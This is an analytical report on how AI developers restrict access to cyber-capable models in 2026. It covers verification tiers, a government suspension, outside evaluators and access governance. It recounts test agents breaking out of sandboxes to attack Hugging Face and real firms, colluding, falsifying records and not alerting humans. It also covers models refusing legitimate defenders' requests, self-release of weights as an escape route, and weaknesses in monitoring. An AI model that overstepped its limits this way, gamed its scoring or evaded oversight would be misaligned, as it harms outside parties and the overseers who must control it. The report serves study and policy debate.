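Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the three tiers that applicants have chosen between since October. The description of the second tier mentions red teams, which are groups that attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

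| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations, which the US government helps to review | Up to 25 | None |

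An individual must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply recent evidence of its work, such as a client's reference. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

Checking people before they use the model matters because the model cannot reliably tell a real security tester from a criminal who claims to have permission to attack a bank. Anthropic's September system card reported that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than an earlier model, Opus 5, to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify.

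Approved users could still lose control of their access, so Anthropic also examines their security. Organisations on the two higher tiers must carry out background checks and use devices they control. Applicants for the lowest tier must replace their API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December, that tier no longer allows long-lived keys.

Anthropic monitors users after approving them. By default, it keeps records of their use of Mythos models for 30 days. Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. A security company needs separate approval to use the model on its clients' behalf, because Anthropic has not vetted those clients.

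### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government issued an export control that ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. A demonstration of the jailbreak had found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that recalling a model over one would halt almost all new releases if the government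 applied the same standard to every developer.

Anthropic later tested other models on the one flaw that the demonstration had exploited. It reported that all of them could exploit it too, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order blocked a dangerous capability that other models still had. But Anthropic was losing sales when it gave this account, and the government may have known more than it told the company. A narrow jailbreak can also be an early sign of a broader one, and Anthropic's launch announcement had disclosed that Britain's AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak after only brief testing.

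The jailbreak worked because defenders and attackers both have to start by finding a flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company admitted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

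In late June, the government let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regain access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The suspension had lasted 19 days.

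The episode showed how quickly a developer can withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers. It also showed that defenders who rely on such a model can lose access to it, since the order took Mythos 5 away from everyone, including organisations that Anthropic had already vetted.

Anthropic had also faced complaints in Fable 5's first days that the model silently gave some users worse help. The company apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

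### Whether defenders get a head start

Anthropic argues that vetted access gives defenders time. In June, the company expected many others to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards.

Defenders seem to have gained time, since even GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview by August. Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June.

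Anthropic said that the slowest part of the work was no longer finding flaws but checking them, reporting them and distributing corrections. If 10,000 flaws were divided equally, each partner would have 200 to correct. At ten a week, that would take 20 weeks, until late October, even if the partner found no more. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so an open model equal to Mythos Preview could be expected between August and November. Some partners would therefore still be correcting flaws when it appeared.

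Developers also have to check their software for flaws again with each new model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had spent the year removing flaws with successive versions of Claude. Its engineer Brian Grinstead said each round left fewer and subtler flaws, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on the company's measures of flaws discovered, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When a rival model eventually matches Mythos 5.2, software that developers checked only with Mythos 5.1 will be exposed.

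It is harder to tell whether the restrictions have kept attackers away. Anthropic (2026) described cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, all involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Effective vetting could explain why none involved Mythos, but so could Mythos's small number of users, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects. The public version, Fable 5, did attract distillers if the American agencies are right that Moonshot took data from it.

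### Defenders whom the models refused

Early access to a model helps organisations look for flaws before an attack, but Hugging Face needed help after one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company turned to open-weight models because closed models refused to help.

Investigators often have to show a model an attacker's code and ask what it does, and a classifier may not be able to tell their request from the attacker's. For example, the security writer AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to explain a malicious program that searched computers for Claude Code's own files. Claude Code refused and directed him to the application form for verified users. In April, Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) also described running into the new restrictions,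 and noted that AI agents greatly speed up a red team's work.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that its safeguards often blocked harmless requests, which two writers' experiences alone cannot establish. The company recorded about 60 per cent fewer hacking-related blocks with Fable 5.2 in November than with Fable 5.1, and said the safeguards were just as robust. If both statements are right, most of the hacking-related requests that Fable 5.1 blocked were probably harmless.

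Defense Access now covers responding to break-ins, but an organisation would need to be approved in advance. If it applies on the day of an attack, it may wait two days for an answer, by which time the intruder may have finished. Hugging Face could use open models at once, without sending evidence of the break-in to another company. But these models were less capable than the best closed models and several months behind them, which put Hugging Face at a disadvantage in investigating an attack by a leading laboratory's agents.

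This supports the open-weight advocates' claim that defenders need models that no developer can deny them, at least until approval is routine. Early access might still prevent other break-ins altogether.

### Who is left off the lists

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, though Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need them. It had chosen organisations whose software could do the most damage if attacked, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate limited places, because everyone who runs a widely used program benefits when its maker fixes a flaw, but it does little for a town's water company that runs old custom software.

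The public could not fully check Anthropic's choices because the company declined to name the 150 organisations it added (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

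The October programme is open to many more applicants, but some will find it hard to join however careful they are. Anthropic said in an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it considered whether an applicant's legal environment might let someone compel access to the model, so a careful hospital could be refused because of its government. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and even skilled individuals cannot apply for the two higher tiers.

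Price also keeps some users from getting the most capable models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that vetting and high prices would widen the gap between organisations that could get the best tools and those that couldn't. Prices have since fallen. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did once its free credits ran out. Volunteers who maintain open-source software may still be unable to afford it, so in August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help them.

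Vetting also affects competition among security companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell protection against hackers, were among the first to receive Mythos Preview. A smaller rival that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but it has to compete using a weaker model until Anthropic approves it.

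## Unreleased models act outside their test environments (2026)

Vetting and filters govern what outsiders may do with a model. Before any outsider gets access, the developer's staff have trained the model, tested it and often used it for their work, which is known as internal deployment. When they test it for dangerous abilities, they usually switch off the classifiers that customers would face, to measure everything it can do. The developer therefore runs the least restricted version of the model, often long before anyone decides who else may use it.

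The law largely leaves developers to decide how to manage the risks of using their models internally. According to Transformer, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but set no minimum standard for their safety practices. Developers send their assessments to California privately, and a single adviser reviews them.

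On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and had posted them on GitHub. Rules about customers could not have prevented this because the model had not been released. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and returned it to internal use.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The next day, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious case. It had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. About 95 per cent of the agents in the incident used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest used a version of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual classifiers.

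Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal service they all used to install software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another such group.

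Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control over parts of its systems, and took private data and four private collections of code. They also used other organisations' accounts and compromised parts of OpenAI's research network. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July, after an alert in its own network.

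METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", data proving it had broken into its target. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They were looking for information about this scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

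METR read the models' reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts, and found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Fortune (2026) had earlier suggested that the models might not have considered their behaviour cheating. One agent went ahead with the attack, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it", and at least one other refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

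METR's findings about motives are less certain than its counts of messages. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not read all the material themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of it. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them.

### Anthropic's three cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each model had to find a flag on a fictional company's network. It was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

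| Model | What it affected | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 computers that ran a harmful program the model had published. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used | Reasoned that publishing the program on the real internet would be wrong, but decided it was in a simulation |
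| An internal research model | One company's online application, which the model found after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 reached its conclusion partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026, which it took as evidence that somebody had staged them. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic noted that the newest model behaved best, but warned against drawing conclusions from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

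These were not the only incidents. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and later paused some training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and running its research model on 25 July.

### Whether the models escaped

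Newspapers quickly returned to the language of boxing. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) used it for models whose way out had not been blocked. Anthropic says none of its models deliberately tried to escape or copied itself out. OpenAI's agents did break through a barrier, and knew they were going beyond their task.

Whether this counts as an escape depends on what the barrier was for. Both companies' barriers failed to confine the models, which affected outside systems that nobody had meant them to reach. As far as anyone has reported, though, the model weights stayed secure, since neither company said that a copy of a model had left its control. OpenAI's agents kept running on OpenAI's computers throughout the attack. Early on 12 July, many of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside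 the agents had ended their runs. If the agents had copied themselves to computers outside OpenAI's control, those copies could have kept running.

Unlike the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, nobody at either company let a model out because it had persuaded them. A few of OpenAI's agents got access to restricted datasets by asking for it, but the break-in did not depend on this. When one agent considered emailing a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea as "social engineering", the security term for manipulating people.

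Some agents did try to persuade others, looking for those with little time left and pressing them to try risky experiments for the benefit of the rest. One agent hesitated to give up its remaining time, but decided to honour its promise after being told that its result would "save hundreds".

Vinge's argument fits the events better than Yudkowsky's game does. Vinge thought a fast mind with enough time would find a flaw in its prison, and OpenAI's agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about. The agents also had advantages over Vinge's lone prisoner, because there were hundreds of them and their tools acted directly on a network.

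The closest prediction of what OpenAI's agents did is Babcock and colleagues' 2016 story of an AGI that broke through barriers to raise its score in *Super Mario Brothers*. The agents also exchanged information and tried hard to control the records of their activity, both of which Babcock and colleagues had wanted containers to prevent. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands the agents had falsified, all in small experiments. OpenAI reported that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI and METR mean different records.

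Yudkowsky's side of the argument had also changed by then. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that developers will not try to box an AI, because an AI that cannot affect the world is useless. It adds that they let AIs run code within limits that are "regularly broken". OpenAI had tried harder than this suggests, but it allowed a small exception, a service for tasks that required additional software, and its agents misused that service to get out.

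The other reading is that these were ordinary engineering failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Its agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents overloaded the shared service until it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing within days. The company says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

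Anthropic likewise called its cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to give the models the right goals). A company has an obvious interest in describing them this way, because a wrongly configured network is easier to fix than a model's behaviour. The description fits the internal model that stopped, but fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising that its target was real.

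OpenAI's agents got out because of engineering failures, but they kept trying partly because of their training, so better sandboxes would not stop the attempts. OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating or for probing parts of its environment that it was not supposed to touch, and that the probing became more common during one of its training runs.

OpenAI also reported that models in ExploitGym could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Even so, a hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers would leave seven, and only one agent was needed to start the main message board. The two readings are compatible because a model can escape through an ordinary flaw just as it can through an exotic one.

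### The model as a threat to its own weights

To survive being switched off, an AI would need a copy of its weights and somewhere to run them. A model uses its weights to compute but cannot read them, and an agent's sandbox does not normally contain them. The AI would therefore have to get them from another computer, as a human thief would.

It would then need suitable hardware. In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, the programmer Sean Goedecke guesses that Claude Mythos needs 20 or 30 of the most powerful chips, so somebody would notice if it used them without permission. But he suggests that a model could post its weights online as the work of a fictitious laboratory. Companies that host open-weight models would then compete to run it at their own expense. This is speculation. Nothing in the July attack suggests that the agents were trying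 to do this, and copying their weights would not have helped them fool a scorer. But if Goedecke is right, a model's size does less to prevent its escape than it seems to.

Most plans for weight security were not written for the case where the model itself is the thief. RAND's 2024 scale, which Google DeepMind's framework also uses, does not include the model as a class of attacker. Anthropic's security standard has been mainly about theft, not escape, since 2024. The draft standard for SL5 is an exception, because it counts the model as a possible insider. Since July, OpenAI has been extending its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning, which looks for warning signs such as attempts to remove data.

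Some defences protect the weights whether a spy or a model tries to copy them. A limit on outgoing data slows both equally. Building that limit into the hardware matters even more against a model, because OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights that might have let them change a software limit. Keeping few copies of the weights, and letting programs use them only through a hardened interface, also helps against both.

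Other measures, such as background checks and the threat of prison, work only against human thieves. RAND also recommended that employees report suspicious colleagues, but OpenAI's agents never reported one another to a human. A developer that lets agents work with its employees' permissions would have to count those agents when it limits access to the weights to a small group. Transformer also describes a case in which a dishonest employee uses an obedient model to steal the model's own weights for a foreign government.

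Requiring two approvals for a copy should still work if both approvers are human, but two instances of the same model do not provide independent checks. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. The agents had their own approval rule, under which any of them could veto a proposal, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before going ahead.

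The same problem affects monitoring. No human team could have read everything OpenAI's agents wrote during the attack, so a developer needs AI models to monitor other models. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, it may treat the same behaviour as acceptable. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious.

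OpenAI eventually confined its research model by securing the model's weights. It moved them to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. OpenAI (2026) says it also deactivated the model and barred its researchers from using it.

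## Outside scrutiny and the concentration of power

Much of what the public knows about the July attack comes from OpenAI and from three investigators whom OpenAI admitted for six days. A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers also decides how closely outsiders may examine the model, which affects what they can find out and how much power the developer has over them.

### What answers, activations and weights can settle

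A researcher with an ordinary account sees only a model's answers. She can use them to test, for example, whether the model's hiring recommendations depend on applicants' names, by submitting a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the name and counting how often the recommendation changes. But answers are poor evidence that a model never does something. If the model gave dangerous advice once in every thousand requests, she would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 3,000 attempts. At a million requests a day, it would give about a thousand dangerous answers.

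Activations are the numbers a model's layers calculate as it processes a text. Suppose a model behaves well in every test, and a researcher wants to know whether that is only because it recognises the tests. She can't find out from its answers, which would be the same either way. If she can read and change the activations, she can compare those from tests with those from ordinary conversations, find a pattern that distinguishes them, and suppress it while rerunning a test. If the model now misbehaves, and suppressing other patterns has no such effect, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test.

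An outside researcher who has the weights can also train the model further, which lets her test whether filtering its training data worked. Suppose a developer has filtered out texts about dangerous viruses, and the model fails every question on the subject. She could fine-tune it on a few dozen harmless questions from the same field. If it then answered dangerous questions, the filter had not removed the knowledge. If it still failed, she would know only that her own attempt had not been enough.

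Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager (2023) studied these needs in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* by reviewing published research and interviewing researchers. They found that a lack of access often held research back, but that different fields needed very different kinds of access. They proposed research APIs that would give researchers more access than customers get, without handing over the weights. One useful feature would be the probabilities the model gives to different tokens. Carlini and colleagues later used this kind of information to recover part of two OpenAI models, which is a reason to offer such features only to approved researchers.

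In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors who see only a model's answers can miss failures, learn little about their causes and reach misleading conclusions. Auditors who can use the weights and activations can attack the model more effectively and study how it works. To limit leaks, a developer could have auditors sign a legal agreement and work through a controlled interface or in a secure room on its premises.

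Casper, Ezell and colleagues also wanted auditors to see information outside the model, such as how the developer trained it and what the developer's own tests found. In 2026, evaluators needed such information to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the acceleration became visible only when evaluators counted models that the companies had not released. A researcher who had only the full weights of every public model would therefore have missed it.

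### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators gained more access to AI companies during 2026, mostly through METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than evaluators had previously had. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. METR expected this to change within months. That July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They were running in a test that OpenAI had started, so this was not quite what METR had described, but METR had been right to examine the companies' internal agents.

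METR also tested the companies' defences against their own agents. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in the spring and found several new vulnerabilities. In the autumn, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Tests like these are impossible through a public API, because customers have no contact with the systems that monitor a company's internal agents.

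In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators in the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story syndicated by NDTV, reported that in later talks over what the evaluators could publish, both companies sought significant control because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and in October it announced three tiers of access.

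| Tier | What the evaluator receives | Who controls publication | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, which studies biological risks |
| Middle | More information | The evaluator, subject to limited redactions | None named |
| Highest | Access much like an employee's | The evaluator, subject to limited redactions | METR |

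Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Staff could talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. The restriction on architecture probably limits what the researchers can do with the weights, since anyone who handles the weights freely can learn a good deal about the architecture.

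Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Anthropic can remove information in certain categories defined in advance but cannot veto a report, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under earlier terms, which would have let Anthropic block the whole review, although Anthropic made no redactions.

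Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose its examiners or send them away, Anthropic chose METR, and METR's access depends only on Anthropic's own commitment.

METR has some protection against this dependence because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations. It raised donation commitments of about $71 million in six months. But the companies give it access and free use of their models, and a company that withdrew both would end most of METR's work there. METR has still criticised companies it works with. In May, METR (2026) wrote of the research-automation section in Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports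 its conclusion."

A separate METR study published in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed the limits of the new access. Over about 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed employees to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for much of the difference. But they reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

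Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a road map" for going faster. His concern is reasonable, because nobody can take back a research technique once it is published. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that the public can't see. This is better than trusting Anthropic's judgement, since METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but six people can provide only a limited check on a company of 5,300.

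The study also raised the question of who decides when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold. An evaluator can publish such a disagreement, but Anthropic decides how to apply its own policy.

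By December, OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluator, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. That month, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, backed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems so they could judge what the models can do and how well the safeguards work, Protothema reported. Most academics have no such access. They can study the internals of open-weight models if they can afford to run them, but those models are several months behind the best closed ones.

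Each outside evaluator with access to a company's systems gives thieves another way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. METR believed they had not reached anything sensitive, and the key worked only for public models. An evaluator with the same access as a company's employees would be a more valuable target, so evaluators need good security too.

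### Who holds the key

Writers on boxing discussed how to contain an AI but said little about who should control it. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper had to be hard to persuade, but nobody asked who had appointed him or whether he might use the AI for himself. Yudkowsky suggested adding more gatekeepers to make persuasion harder, not to give more people a say. Babcock and colleagues worried that an employee or a spy might break the container, but assumed that the laboratory should own it. Bostrom did write about the political problem of controlling the people whom AI empowers, though he treated it separately from the problem of controlling the AI.

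The omission mattered less when the gatekeeper's only task was to keep a dangerous machine away from everyone. A company that sells access has to choose who gets it, and those choices affect its income. Shevlane recognised that his theory of structured access invited the objection that developers might choose badly about who should have which abilities, especially when they had something to sell, and might not have to answer to anyone.

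He began his reply by asking what open release distributes. He borrowed the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom to act and a power over how others act. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as she likes, but no power over how anyone else uses it. "Democratising" AI can mean letting many people use it or letting people decide together how to build and deploy it. These aims can conflict, because a community cannot enforce a rule it has agreed on once everyone has a copy.

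A woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic picture made with a modified image generator, for example, gains nothing from her own freedom to download the program, and she can't stop others from using it. Still, freedom can protect people from a developer's power even if it gives them no say in common rules. Hugging Face was able to investigate the July attack with open models after closed ones had refused. Anthropic silently made Fable 5 less helpful to people working on competing models, which it could not have done to users with their own copies. The argument also offers little to customers under structured access, who have neither that freedom nor a say in the rules. Shevlane accepted this, writing that the only way to distribute the developer's power was to place structured access within a wider system of governance.

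He also doubted that wide availability makes power more equal. If everyone could buy modern handcuffs, police officers would benefit most, because the law lets them make arrests. An employee can't use AI surveillance software on her boss, even if she can easily get it. Many AI systems are most useful to people who already have money, data or legal authority. Structured access could even restrain the powerful, for instance if a developer refused access to a government that wanted a model for political repression.

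Events have partly supported him. Kimi K3 is free to download, but running it takes a rack of expensive processors. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, notes in his foreword to the report by Stinckwich and colleagues that no AI system has yet been formally recognised as a digital public good, a certification for open technology that serves development. However, small firms can rent open models cheaply from cloud companies. Even if the powerful gain the most from wide release, narrow release does not necessarily help them less. Vetted access favoured them much more directly, since Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among the first to receive Mythos Preview.

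Shevlane's argument also leaves out the developer's own use of its models. A company that restricts its best model to a few customers, or to none, can still use it without those restrictions. The Week's *Anthropic* cites a *Washington Post* report that Amodei described to his staff a future "in which AI companies have the power of nation-states". Describing that future doesn't mean he wants it, but limits on customers' access would do little to prevent it.

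### Whether the public rules arrived

The last part of the reply is that developers need not be the ones who decide who gets access to what. Shevlane suggested that governments could set standards for which abilities a developer may offer, in what form and to whom, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. Governments could also require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. Independent civil society bodies might set the standards instead.

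Few such rules existed by the end of 2026. The laws of the European Union, California and New York cover how developers manage risks and secure their models, but mostly let developers choose their own users and evaluators. The accord that Anthropic and others signed at the White House in September includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary.

The American government intervened in access case by case. In May, thezvi reported in *AI #167* that the White House wanted to see new models early and be able to veto their release, and that it had already vetoed an expansion of access to Mythos. In June, the government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a letter that, according to Anthropic, did not explain the danger. A contents line in thezvi's *AI #172* says the government also told CAISI, its testing centre, to stop publishing evaluations,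 but results from CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 came out later.

These cases show that a government can overrule a developer, but they do not give the public the kind of control Shevlane had in mind. A shopkeeper can read the law on alcohol in advance and challenge a wrong decision in court, whereas an unexplained order moves power from a company to a few officials without giving users any more control.

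Companies are also helping to write future AI rules. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic would have overridden a large part of state AI law. He thought the bill had some good provisions but was not clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would make it extremely hard for the government to block a company's systems. Amodei replied at length, listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including supporting California's law and delaying Mythos.

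### Moving the decision elsewhere

Toh and Jain propose that public bodies, not developers, sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use systems in the first tier for learning, even anonymously, and download their weights. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger systems in the second tier. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, and nobody could download the weights.

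A system's tier would depend on its abilities, how independently it acts, how much harm it could do in its field, its purpose, and its safety record. If these factors pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply. A tutoring program that could also acquire resources and start other agents would therefore leave the learning tier, regardless of its label. But much of an agent's independence comes from its scaffolding, which users can add after they download a model, so a regulator would have to judge what people could turn the model into as well as what the developer submitted.

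Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign the tiers. Developers assign them now and can do so quickly, but no independent party checks their decisions. Legal thresholds carry more authority but are imprecise and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that would certify each decision against published tests, with an international organisation setting common standards. Such a body could stop a developer in its own country from publishing dangerous weights, but would have no power over Moonshot or Z.ai unless China took part.

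The shared hosting body that Shevlane proposed would go further by running the models as well as deciding who could use them. University laboratories might welcome this, but a company such as OpenAI already has servers and its business depends on choosing its customers, so it would probably join only if the law required it.

Required audits would change less, and legislators have found them easier to adopt. Illinois will require them from 2028. The company would still decide who gets access, but an audit would make a bad decision harder to hide. How much harder depends on terms like those METR had to negotiate, including who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and who can delete parts of the report. The 2028 start is a weakness because Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate research as soon as early 2027. A federal law that overrode state rules might also cancel the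 requirement before it took effect.

In an essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build the next one, and let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Le Pogam also expected that rules for the largest laboratories would let them shape the law and shut out rivals.

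His complaint about officials applies to any scheme that gives the decision to a public body, and the unexplained June order shows that the complaint is plausible. Courts and elections can restrain a regulator in ways that they can't restrain a company's access team, but only if the regulator publishes its rules and reasons.
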